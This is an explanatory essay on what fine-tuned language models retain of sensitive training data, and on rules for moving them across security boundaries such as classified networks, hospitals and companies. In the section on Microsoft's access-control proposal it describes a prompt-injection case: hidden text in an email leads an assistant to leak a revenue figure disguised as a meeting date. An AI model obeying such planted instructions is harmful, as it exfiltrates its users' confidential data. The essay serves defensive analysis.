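# Checking What a Trained Model Retains Before Moving It Across a Security Boundary

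## How sensitive data gets into a model and what it means to move one

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Organisations that want one suited to their own work often take an existing model, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. If that dataset holds intelligence reports, patient letters or a company's source code, the new model may retain some of the material. This becomes a problem when somebody wants to use the model where the data itself may not go. A security boundary separates two settings with different rules on who may see which data, such as a classified and an unclassified network, or a hospital's records and the outside world. The recipient is whoever can use or inspect the model after it has crossed the boundary.

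### How fine-tuning changes the weights

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers. A large model has billions of them. Text enters the model as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The convoy will leave at dawn". After the first five words, the base model might give "dawn" a probability of 2%. The training program then computes the loss, a measure of error equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. At 2% the loss is about 3.9. At 60% it would be about 0.5, and at 100% zero.

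The program then works out, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. This quantity is the gradient. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice the program averages the loss over many tokens from many documents before each step, takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and often goes through the whole dataset more than once.

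Feldman (2026) points out in *The Collection Fallacy* that after training, the model holds no stored copy of the documents, only a changed set of weights. But a user may still be able to get text back out. After enough training steps on the convoy sentence, anyone who types its first five words may receive the sixth. Feldman accepts that models have reproduced passages from their training data, particularly passages that occur often or have unusual wording.

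The training step that makes "dawn" more likely also shifts the model's predictions for other sentences about convoys, departures and times of day, because they all depend on the same weights. This is why fine-tuning a model on a thousand intelligence summaries makes it better at writing new ones. But the updates through which the model learns the form of a summary also make it more likely to repeat a particular summary, and no setting in the training program separates the two effects.

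### What training leaves on disk

A model is usually a folder of several files, which differ in how much of the sensitive data went into them. Full fine-tuning produces a complete new set of weights, as large as the base model's. Another method, which needs fewer computing resources, leaves the base weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that holds only the changes. A common design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), writes the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, thin matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 have about 65,500 entries in total.

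An adapter is convenient at a security boundary because it can be separated from the base model. If the organisation sends only the base model, nothing from the fine-tuning data goes with it, provided that nobody has merged the adapter into the base weights. Sending the adapter may send sensitive data too, because even a small adapter is large enough to hold some. A model with 128 such matrices would have an adapter of about 8.4 million numbers, or 17 megabytes at two bytes each, and a secret memo takes up a few kilobytes.

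Training programs also save checkpoints, copies of the weights at intervals, so that a crash does not waste the whole run. With each checkpoint they usually save the optimiser state, the running totals that the program uses to choose its next step. The widely used Adam optimiser keeps two such numbers for every weight it trains, an average of recent gradients and an average of their squares, both computed from the training data. Most training logs record only the loss at each step, but some contain sample outputs or the text of a batch that caused an error. If an organisation examines only the final weights but ships the whole folder, it releases these other files unchecked.

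### Retrieval: leaving the weights alone

Keeping the documents out of training avoids much of the problem. In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, the documents stay in a separate store. When a user asks a question, the system searches the store and gives the model the question along with the passages it finds. The model uses those passages to write an answer, and its weights don't change.

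*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how US intelligence agencies use a commercial model without training it on classified reports. When an analyst who covers Iraq asks for the latest count of warships in the Persian Gulf, the system searches a library that holds only documents the analyst has clearance to see, then passes the relevant reports to the model on a secure server. If the same analyst asks about Chinese military technology, the system can't give a classified answer, because the library contains no reports on the subject and the model was never trained on any. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs one of the companies building these systems, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant is trained on all of an agency's secrets.

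The US Intelligence Community (2024) makes the same distinction in its interim guidance on foundation models (large general-purpose models). "Modification" changes a model's weights, for example by training it further on data an agency has collected. "Augmentation" extends what a model can do without changing its weights, for example by connecting it to more data.

An administrator can delete a document from a retrieval store or restrict it to certain users, but cannot do either to a document's influence on the weights. A model that has only worked with documents through retrieval is also easy to clear for a move. The administrator computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, for the weights before and after use. If the two hashes match, the weights contain nothing from the documents. The store, saved conversations and any temporary caches still need attention, but those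 are ordinary files.

Organisations still fine-tune because retrieval supplies facts but does little to teach a model a task or a house style. Some use both methods. AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, an opinion piece by US Army programme manager Brandon Stackpole, describes training a model on classified libraries inside a system with no outside connection, then requiring it to find and cite documents for every answer instead of relying on memory. That requirement may well make the answers more reliable, but it governs how the system behaves on its home network and removes nothing from the weights. A recipient who runs the model without the document store can still ask it to answer from memory.

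### What the recipient gains

Moving a model across a security boundary can give the recipient different levels of access. A recipient with black-box access can only send queries to a model that somebody else runs, while one with white-box access holds the weights. Some black-box services return only text, while others also return the probabilities the model assigned to tokens, which are words or parts of words.

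| What the recipient gets | What the recipient can do | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Send prompts and read the results | Filter answers, log and limit queries, withdraw access |
| Text answers and token probabilities | Also test guesses, by comparing how probable the model makes each one | The same |
| The weights | Run the model without limit or record, inspect its internal values, train it further, compare it with the base model | Rely on contracts and the law |

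Token probabilities can reveal more than the model's text does. A recipient who suspects that a convoy leaves at dawn can compare the probabilities of "dawn", "noon" and "midnight" directly, instead of hoping that the model produces the word. An unusually high probability for one of them is informative even if the model never prints it.

Handing over the weights is also irreversible. The recipient can keep the file for years and try attacks that nobody had invented when the owner approved the transfer. The transfer also removes some protections immediately. Feldman, writing about agencies that build and run their own models, considers the risk of memorised passages increasingly manageable and lists four safeguards: noise added during training, filters on the output, deliberate attempts to make the model leak before deployment, and logs of its output after deployment. Those agencies can use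 all four. But filters and logs are not part of the weights, so a recipient can run the model without them.

Outsiders can also obtain weights that no one decided to publish. Scale AI reports in *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) that it fine-tuned a small open model to write intelligence products for a customer in the Department of War (the Pentagon). The model runs on devices that officers carry into the field and works when communications are down. Scale AI does not state whether the training data was classified. If it was, anyone who captured a device and got past its protections would have white-box access to a model trained on classified data.

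### Three cases

Three cases recur in what follows, one of them a real plan and two of them typical situations.

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, the training would take place in a data centre accredited for classified projects, where a copy of a model would be paired with the data. The Pentagon would still own the data, though company staff with the right clearance might see it in rare cases. Before this, commercial language models had answered questions in classified settings but had not trained on the material, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Officials planned to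 start with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

The security boundary may lie within the Defense Department itself. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, was mainly concerned that staff could obtain information above their clearance if the whole department shared one model. He considered publication a lesser danger because the trained versions would serve only the military. Owning the data also does not determine who controls a model trained on it. A panel on the US national laboratories, covered in OrangeSlices AI's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data*, asked who controls models trained on several laboratories' classified data and found no settled answer.

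In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to deploy their AI systems on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). In July the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos announced that they would install CoreWeave's AI platform inside the sealed facilities where agencies handle classified intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other vendors', a senior official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). These developments supply the models and computers that the March plan would need, but they concern running models, and none of them shows that training on classified data has begun. Official rules have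 so far concentrated on what goes into a system. In a notice of 30 March, ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the US classification system, barred agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to unaccredited environments, but the notice has no provision on the status of trained weights.

The second case is a hospital model that researchers fine-tune on discharge letters to assign diagnosis codes. They work in a secure research environment (usually called a trusted research environment in Britain), a controlled facility where approved researchers analyse personal data and staff check outputs before they leave. Staff can check a table of averages by reading it, but they can't check several gigabytes of weights that way. Another hospital wants the model and asks for the weights because it does not want to send its own patients' letters to an outside server.

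In the third case, a software company has fine-tuned a code model on its private repositories, and a partner or subsidiary wants to use it. The repositories contain proprietary algorithms, customer names in test files and perhaps a password left in by mistake. The company could keep the weights and offer the model as a service. Even this black-box access would give users many chances to extract data, because a coding assistant handles a great many requests, and a typical request gives the model the beginning of a file to continue, which is also a natural way to extract a memorised file. German describes the same worry at law firms, drug companies and banks, whose internal files would make an assistant valuable to them but dangerous if a competitor obtained it.

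### Why nobody can search a model for forbidden passages

A reviewer who clears a document for release can read all of it, search it for a codename and black out a paragraph. If a model was trained on a sentence about a convoy, searching its weights for the word "convoy" will find nothing, whether or not the model can complete the sentence correctly. Training on the sentence changes a vast number of weights by tiny amounts, and thousands of other sentences change the same weights, so the sentence isn't stored at any particular place in the file.

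A passage that a model has memorised exists only as a tendency to produce certain tokens after certain others, so testers have to run the model to look for it. They cannot try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 prompts of only twenty tokens, and a memorised passage may appear only after its exact opening words. They therefore test a sample, and choosing a good one generally requires knowing the sensitive data and working on the restricted side of the boundary. The results also need interpretation. The model may give the substance of a report in different words, which a text comparison would miss. It may also produce a "secret" that the base model could have inferred from public sources, in which case the fine-tuning data need not be the source.

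Anyone about to move a model needs evidence that the intended recipient, with the kind of access they will have, cannot recover the sensitive data from the model's files. Records of the model's history can be enough if it never trained on the data. If it did, the claim must hold for every prompt and technique the recipient might try. It also means little until somebody specifies what "the data" includes, which could be the exact wording of a paragraph, the time a convoy leaves, or just the fact that a particular patient's letter was in the training set.

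## What a model can retain: text, facts, membership, patterns and skills

A model can retain its training data in five senses, and a test for one can miss the other four. The examples in the table use an imaginary model that an agency has fine-tuned on a thousand intelligence reports, one of which contains the sentence "The convoy will leave at dawn".

| Sense | The model retains the data in this sense if | Example |
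|---|---|---|
| Verbatim text | it continues a passage from the training data word for word when given the opening | It recites the rest of the convoy report |
| Facts | it gives information from the training data, in any wording, that it could not have given without that data | Asked when the convoy departs, it answers "around sunrise" |
| Membership | somebody with access to it can tell, better than by guessing, whether a particular record was in the training data | A person holding a copy of the report can tell that the model trained on it |
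| Patterns in the whole dataset | somebody can learn from it something about the dataset that no single record states | Most of the thousand reports concern one port |
| Skills | it does a task better on new material because of the training | It writes better summaries of next year's reports |

A test for verbatim text has to set a length, because many models would guess "dawn" from the first five words of the sentence without having memorized it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) mostly used passages of 50 tokens. They gave the model the first 25 and counted the passage as completed only if the model, taking the most probable token at each step, produced the other 25 exactly. This test misses a copy with one altered comma, so they also define a looser version that allows a limited number of edits.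 No single length suits every secret, since a password, for example, is far shorter than 50 tokens.

### Reproduction and counterfactual memorisation

A completed passage shows that a model can produce some text, but not where the ability came from. Most models can finish the Lord's Prayer, and they would still do so if an agency removed the one report that quotes it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, therefore compare models that trained on a record with models that did not. For a record x they define:

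memorisation of x = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly given the true text before each one. A record scores near zero if every model predicts it well or if no model learns it.

The researchers estimated the scores by training 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from the other 300. The researchers needed more than a single pair of models because random variation between training runs obscures the effect of one document. A news report about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28, meaning the models trained on it correctly predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens than the models that weren't. A notice about new stock options scored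 only 0.04, because the collection also held near-identical notices for other companies.

Repeating a text makes a model more likely to reproduce it but lowers the counterfactual memorisation score of each copy. Among repeated documents, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the score and the number of near-copies. These low scores could easily mislead the owner of a sensitive model. If a codename appears in 200 reports, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so every report scores low even though the model readily produces the codename. The owner should instead compare models trained with and without all 200 reports.

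The base model lacks both the secret and the skill of writing intelligence reports, so the fine-tuned model will do better than it even on reports that neither has trained on. A second model, fine-tuned on similar reports that don't contain the secret, is a fairer "without" model.

### Measuring memorisation in bits

Counterfactual scores are averages over many training runs, but the owner has only one finished model to move. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, propose a measure that applies to a single model. It is based on text compression. A program that compresses text using a model's probabilities needs −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. The word "dawn" takes 5.6 bits if a reference model gives it a probability of 2%, and 0.7 bits if the fine-tuned model gives it 60%. The fine-tuned model therefore holds 4.9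 more bits of information about that word than the reference model does.

Morris and colleagues call this quantity unintended memorisation. For a whole record it is:

(bits needed with the reference model) − (bits needed with whichever of the two models predicts the record better)

The reference model stands in for general knowledge of how such text works, and whatever it can already predict counts as generalisation. For example, if a training record asks for 2 to the power of 100, a model may answer correctly because it can do arithmetic, and the measure should not count that as memorising the record. The result depends heavily on the choice of reference. An agency's routine jargon would count as memorised if the reference were a model of public text. If the reference were instead trained on other reports from the same agency, only what is peculiar to these reports would count.

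Morris and colleagues measured how much models can memorise by training them on random tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added sequences, the total that a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. When trained on real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached this capacity, then memorised less of them and began to learn general patterns. If the rate holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Many fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than that, so a model of that size would have room to memorise them.

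At this rate, an adapter with 20 million weights could hold at most 72 million bits, or about 9 megabytes. That figure is an extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues trained every weight of their models from scratch, whereas an adapter works through a base model whose weights stay fixed. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports that adapters trained on the same kind of random data stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight, which gives 5 to 8.5 megabytes for the same 20-million-weight adapter. Adapters of nearly equal size stored about 1.5 times as much when attached to the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, as when attached to its attention layers, which combine information across tokens.

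All of these figures describe how much a model stored under ordinary training, and a better training method might store more. The only strict limit is the size of the file, which is 40 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Random data is the hardest kind to store. Ordinary prose compresses well, so 9 megabytes of capacity could hold several times that much readable text.

### How much of the room fine-tuning uses

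An adapter's capacity is a poor guide to what it contains. In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter of 2.2 million weights on 2,000 three-digit additions, which raised the model's accuracy on new sums from 77% to about 95%. They then measured how much better the adapter predicted the answers it had trained on than the answers to comparable new sums. After correcting for differences in difficulty, they found an advantage of about 193 bits, or 24 bytes, across all 2,000 examples, so almost everything the adapter had learned was the general skill of addition.

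They got a very different result when they planted secrets in the data. The adapter's task was to read a field from a personnel record supplied in the prompt, and a few training examples asked for a code that appeared only in the answer. The adapter reached 100% on the intended task and also stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. Eight-digit codes, which carry 26.4 bits each, took more repetition:

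| Times the code appeared in the training data | Bits stored, out of 26.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 23.8 |

An adapter that stores 4.5 bits of a code will almost never print it, but it makes the correct code about 23 times (2^4.5) as probable as it would be under random guessing. That could help someone confirm that the record was in the training data.

The training method also affected what the model retained. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples answers from the model and rewards correct ones. The model practically never produced a secret code by chance, so it received almost no rewards for the codes and stored none of them. On the additions, it reached the same accuracy as before while storing about 57 bits specific to the training examples. An owner who wants the skill without the records may therefore do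 better with reinforcement learning. But the evidence comes from one small model and two artificial tasks, and the method reinforces answers that the model already gives often.

### Text the model never trained on

A model can complete a long passage even if its training data contained no exact copy of it. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion weights from scratch and found about 150,000 passages it could complete. When they deleted only exact copies of those passages from the data and trained a new model on the rest, the new model still completed up to 40% of them.

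To find the cause, they searched the original data for text resembling a random sample of these passages, and every time they found near-copies that the filter had missed. A stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, cut the share to about 1%. The remaining passages were mostly predictable text, such as counting in Roman numerals.

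They also produced the effect on purpose. They took recent texts that the models could not have trained on, including part of a newspaper article, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens in different places in each copy with random ones. After fine-tuning on the damaged copies, even a model with half a billion weights could reproduce the original, although no copy contained more than a fragment of it intact.

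A model has leaked sensitive material if it produces text that a model trained without any of that material would not have produced. By this test, reciting the alphabet of a secret cipher is a leak, whether the cipher came from the report under review or from a damaged copy in an email, but continuing a list of Roman numerals is not. In an archive where reports quote one another and go through several drafts, deleting only the final version of a report leaves most of its wording in the training data.

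### Facts without quotations, and facts nobody wrote down

A model can correctly answer questions about a report's contents without quoting it. *Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee outside the personnel department who learns the company's pay policies, in paraphrase, from a model fine-tuned on that department's files.

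Paraphrasing classified information is as serious as quoting it. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the US rules for classification, defines information to include "any knowledge that can be communicated", and its rules on carrying markings forward apply to anyone who paraphrases or restates a classified source. A tester therefore has to ask the model questions and judge the meaning of its answers. The tester also needs a baseline for the score. If the possible answers to a question about a convoy are dawn, noon and midnight, a model that guesses at random will be right about a third of the time, and a base model that has read about convoys may do better.

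Sometimes a secret appears in no single document but can be worked out from several. Under the same order, an agency may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that meets the standard for classification and that none of them reveals alone. For example, one file might record a fuel delivery, another a cancelled week of leave and a third a road closure. A reviewer could clear each file, yet together they may reveal the date of an operation. A model fine-tuned on all three might infer that date.

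*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) warned that future models might piece together military or business secrets in this way. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) showed that models can do it, at least in artificial tasks. A model fine-tuned only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities could identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without any of the distances in the prompt. Other models, trained on single coin flips, could determine whether the coin was biased. No single flip contains that fact, so this is also a clear case of a model retaining a pattern in the whole dataset.

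The ability varies with the base model. In a related test reported in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models learned facts about fictitious chatbots and had to work out which chatbot had produced a piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded and the smaller GPT-4o mini did not. If an agency trains a stronger base model on the same cleared documents, it should test for compiled secrets again. The Pentagon's plan to begin with unclassified data lowers the risk of a leak, but it does not rule out a leak of compiled secrets.

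False answers complicate the testing. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the mechanism that lets models draw correct conclusions from new facts also leads them to link things that merely occurred together. So a model may give a date for an operation that nobody has planned. Only someone with access to the restricted files can tell this false answer from a real disclosure, and that person must first work out which combinations of harmless facts would be sensitive.

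### The patient whose presence gives away the diagnosis

Suppose a clinic that treats only HIV fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters. The model's outputs never include a patient's name or answers to questions about individuals. An insurer that holds some of a woman's medical paperwork finds that the model predicts her letter unusually well, and concludes that the letter was in the training data. Since every patient in the dataset has HIV, the insurer now has her diagnosis. If the model had come from a general hospital, the insurer would have learned only that she had been a patient there.

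Membership, meaning whether a passage was in the training data, can be detected even when no text can be extracted. In some of the experiments by Morris and colleagues, a simple membership test scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, although they could not extract a single passage. The models in these experiments had small training sets relative to their size, and the score fell towards 0.5 as the training set grew. Fine-tuning datasets are often small, so the results for very large training sets offer an owner little reassurance.

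Conclusions about a patient don't always come from the patient's own record. The model may have learned that a certain combination of drugs usually means HIV, and a recipient could use that to infer that a man has HIV even if his letters were never in the dataset. This is medical knowledge drawn from many patients, so deleting one letter wouldn't prevent the inference, even for a patient who was in the dataset.

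### Which sense matters for which data

For classified data, facts matter most, including those that emerge only when separate pieces of information are combined. Exact wording matters mainly because it carries facts, although it may also identify a source. Membership usually matters less, except where the existence of a report is secret. Patterns can reveal more than they seem to. For example, if a model has unusually detailed knowledge of one port, a foreign service may infer that the agency is watching that port.

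Even a skill can be sensitive. The executive order allows agencies to classify intelligence methods and the capabilities of systems. Anyone who receives a model that can identify a type of submarine from its sound can tell that somebody has recorded that submarine, and gains a classified capability even if no recording can be recovered from the weights.

With medical data, the concern is the individual patient, so membership and personal facts matter most. The second hospital normally wants the model's skill at assigning diagnosis codes, and the research often aims to find general patterns about disease. Patterns become a problem when they describe a group small enough to recognise, such as the residents of one village.

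How to test for proprietary data depends on the kind of secret. Verbatim text matters for passwords, which are useless with one wrong character, and for source code, where copyright protects the wording. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) addresses the legal side and argues that talk of models storing information is "not merely metaphorical", since the weights encode information that determines how probable a model makes a given text. This implies that a passage can be present in the weights to a degree. For a proprietary algorithm, the company has to test for facts, because a competitor can use the algorithm just as well when the model explains it in different words or writes new code that does the same thing. If the company's advantage lies in how well the model performs a task, the skill is the asset, and there may be no version of the model worth sharing that leaves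 it out.

### Why removing one kind can leave the others

A small change can stop a model from reciting a passage without removing much information about it. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives each of a passage's 25 tokens a probability of 90%. It can recite the passage and encodes it in 3.8 bits, compared with perhaps 100 bits for the base model. An engineer then alters the weights so that the probability of one correct token falls to 40% and that of a wrong token rises to 45%. The model picks the wrong token, departs from the passage and fails the verbatim test. But when given the true text, it still encodes the passage in 5 bits. Anyone with a copy of the passage can therefore tell that the model trained on it, and a reworded question may still bring out the content.

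*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) reports a similar result for models that had gone through unlearning, which is meant to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. Standard tests of the models' output suggested that the unlearning had worked, but a simple classifier could still identify records from the data the models should have lost. It did so by reading their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

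Measures aimed at single records have the opposite weakness, because they leave in place whatever many records have in common. Deleting one discharge letter does not hide a clinic's speciality, and deleting one report does not hide an agency's interest in a port. Bhatt and colleagues raise this objection to differential privacy, which in its standard form limits the influence of one record at a time, while a company's secrets are often spread across groups of related documents. Limiting the influence of a whole group requires much more noise in training, which also weakens the skill the company fine-tuned the model to learn.

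## The rule that a model inherits the restrictions on its training data

Under the inheritance rule, a model carries the same access restrictions as its training data, so only people allowed to see all of that data may use the model. An owner who cannot test for everything the model might retain can apply this rule instead of testing.

The argument for the rule has two premises. The first is that the finished weights depend on every training document, because each document contributes to some gradient step and each step changes the weights from which the next one starts. The second is that no test can rule out every way of getting the data back, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts and a recipient who holds the weights can wait for better attacks. If both premises are true, the owner should treat the model as though it contained every secret in its training data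 and give it only to people cleared for all of that data.

Both premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion also rests on a judgement about how much risk to accept. A model's dependence on its training data can be slight. The adapter that learned addition in the experiment by Tan and colleagues kept almost nothing specific to its training examples, yet under the rule it would face the same restrictions as an adapter that had stored every secret code. Governments don't apply this standard to people. An analyst who has read Top Secret reports for ten years may teach an unclassified university course, although much of what the analyst knows comes from those reports. But the analyst knows which facts are secret and can go to prison for revealing them. Neither safeguard applies to a model, and a recipient can question it without limit.

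This rule is cautious, but the owner doesn't need to test the model. If every recipient may read every training document, it hardly matters what the model retains or how cleverly they question it.

### Labels that only rise

The rule is older than language models. In the early 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, developed a mathematical model of computer security for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one machine. In their model, every file and running program has a level, such as Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. A program may not read a file above its level. It also may not write to a file below its level, because it could copy more highly classified information into that file.

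A training program that reads Secret reports has to run at Secret or above, and the weights it writes are labeled Secret or above. The computer assigns the label without examining the weights, so it would give the same label to a file of random numbers written by the same program.

Dorothy Denning published a more general version in 1976. Classified material often belongs to a compartment as well as a level, which limits it to people working on a particular subject. When a program combines several inputs, the output takes the highest level among them and every compartment that any of them carries:

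label of the model = (highest level of any input, all compartments of all inputs)

A fine-tuned model's inputs are the base model and every training document. Suppose an agency fine-tunes a public base model on 998 Secret reports about Iraq, one Secret report about submarines and one Top Secret report about Iraq. The model is Top Secret and carries both the Iraq and submarine compartments. An analyst with Secret clearance for Iraq may read 998 of the thousand reports but may not use the model. If the agency has the model write 10,000 sample summaries and trains a second model on them, the second model gets the same label.

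US rules for classified documents work in much the same way. Someone who writes a paper from several classified sources must carry forward the sources' markings, and under Executive Order 13526 the paper stays classified for the longest period that applies to any source.

The rule restricts only moves to a lower level, so an agency may freely move a model to a higher one. Feldman mentions Defense Llama, which runs on classified government networks. Scale AI made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model on military doctrine, humanitarian law and intelligence guides. If all of that material is unclassified, the model could move back to a lower level, provided nobody has since trained it on classified data.

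### Approved downgrading

Under these restrictions alone, a Secret network could never send even unclassified information to a lower level. Bell and LaPadula therefore allowed for trusted programs, which may write to a lower level because someone has established that they won't misuse the exemption. Agencies make similar exceptions for documents. An authorised official can review a report, remove the sensitive parts and approve the rest for a lower level.

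Encryption is a useful comparison for models. An approved encryption device turns a Secret message into scrambled text that can travel over public lines. The scrambled text depends on every letter of the message, so a strict inheritance rule would make it Secret too. Governments let it out because cryptographers have studied the method and have strong reasons to believe that nobody can recover the message without the key. Their confidence doesn't come from searching the scrambled text for the message and failing to find it.

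So even if a model depends on secret data, its owner can ask for a downgrade. The official who approves it needs a reason to believe recipients can't recover the data, and can't get that reason by reading the weights like a report. Failed attempts to extract the data are evidence, but they resemble the failed search of the scrambled text. A mathematical limit on what training can retain, such as the one differential privacy provides, is closer to the argument for encryption.

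### Microsoft's version for company files

In September 2025, Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft argued that companies should apply the inheritance rule to models fine-tuned on internal files. Each file in a company's system normally has an access control list, which names the users or groups who may open it. Under the researchers' security principle, a company may give a user a fine-tuned model only if the user may open every document in the fine-tuning data. They assume the base model is public and adds no restrictions of its own.

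They reject the usual alternatives because these only make a leak less likely. Removing duplicates and personal details before training doesn't guarantee that nothing will leak. An output filter can detect a credit card number, but it can't determine whether an answer came from a file that the user isn't allowed to open.

Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack on an email assistant that uses retrieval to show how a leak can pass unnoticed. Bob asks Alice to suggest a day for a meeting. Hidden text in his message instructs the assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose the date with that number. The assistant finds the figure, $7 million, and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd and sends it. The secret came from a retrieved document, but a filter on a fine-tuned model's answers would have the same difficulty spotting a secret disguised this way. For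 leaks from fine-tuned weights, Bhatt and colleagues rely on earlier studies and report no measurements of their own.

The rule can leave a model with hardly any users. Suppose each employee may open a random 99% of a company's documents. The chance that a given employee may open all of 1,000 training documents is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Real permissions are much less random, because a few lists, such as "everyone in finance", govern most files. Bhatt and colleagues take advantage of this by choosing the documents and the users together.

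### An example with three users and four documents

Imagine a small company with three employees and these permissions:

| Document | Amy | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff handbook | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Sales plan | yes | yes | no |
| 3. Price list | yes | yes | no |
| 4. Salary review | yes | no | yes |

If the company trains a model on all four documents, only Amy may use it. If the company wants a model that everyone may use, it can train only on the handbook.

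A biclique consists of a group of users and a group of documents that every one of those users may open. For any biclique, the company may train a model on the documents and give it to the users. When an administrator names the users in advance, the program collects every document that all of them may open. For Ben and Cara, that is only the handbook.

When the administrator has no preference, the program looks for the biclique with the highest product, the number of users multiplied by the number of documents. Finding it for certain is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. The program starts from each distinct access list and collects every document that everyone on the list may open. It then adds any other user who may open all of those documents. After discarding results with too few users or documents, it picks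 the one with the highest product.

| Starting list | Documents they may all open | Users who may open all of these | Users × documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy, Ben, Cara | 1 | Amy, Ben, Cara | 3 |
| Amy, Ben | 1, 2, 3 | Amy, Ben | 6 |
| Amy, Cara | 1, 4 | Amy, Cara | 4 |

The company trains the model on documents 1, 2 and 3 and gives it to Amy and Ben. Cara may not use it, even to ask about the handbook.

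The shortcut checks only lists that some document has, so it can miss the best answer. If Amy shares one file with Ben, another with Cara and a third with Dan, each list gives two users and one document, for a product of 2. A model for Amy alone could use all three files, for a product of 3. Bhatt and colleagues think such misses are unlikely in large companies, where a few lists cover many documents. An early version of the method is part of Copilot Tuning, a Microsoft product that lets large companies fine-tune models on their own files.

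Permissions can also change after training. If Ben changes jobs and loses access to the price list, the company has to withdraw the model from Ben or train another one without that document. Bhatt and colleagues leave this problem to future work, along with access lists that were wrong from the start. They do address output that reaches other people. If Amy uses the model to draft an email to Cara, the draft might reveal a price that Cara isn't allowed to see, so the assistant should switch to a model that both are allowed to use, or to a public one if no such model exists.

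The rule also falls short when a combination of documents is more sensitive than any one of them. An analyst may have permission to read separate files on a fuel delivery, a cancelled week of leave and a road closure. Together, the files may reveal the date of an operation, which has a higher classification. A program that checks permissions one document at a time would let the analyst use a model trained on all three. To prevent this, an agency would have to classify the training set as a whole and let the model inherit that classification.

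### The intelligence agencies' interim guidance

US intelligence agencies have a related rule in the Intelligence Community's interim guidance on foundation models, which became public in November 2024. The guidance applies to "covered information", the data that falls under each agency's guidelines from the Attorney General. This includes information about US persons, chiefly citizens, permanent residents and American companies. The guidance is mainly meant to protect Americans' privacy and doesn't deal with security clearances.

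Before fine-tuning a model on covered information, an agency must have an authorised purpose and determine that its guidelines allow the use. It must then follow the guidelines' rules on use, querying, retention and dissemination "where applicable". For information obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it must also coordinate with the Justice Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Rules on searching the data may also apply to prompts. For example, Executive Order 12333, the main order governing US intelligence work, limits how staff may search data collected under it, and the same limits cover prompts to any model that an agency has trained further on such data.

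The provision most relevant to a security boundary is at the end of the guidance. It does not authorise an agency to share a model with another intelligence agency or an outsider if the agency has trained the model on its collected information or connected it to that information. Each proposal to share such a model needs separate consideration under the relevant law and policy. An exception could still be approved, but the guidance doesn't specify what evidence would justify one.

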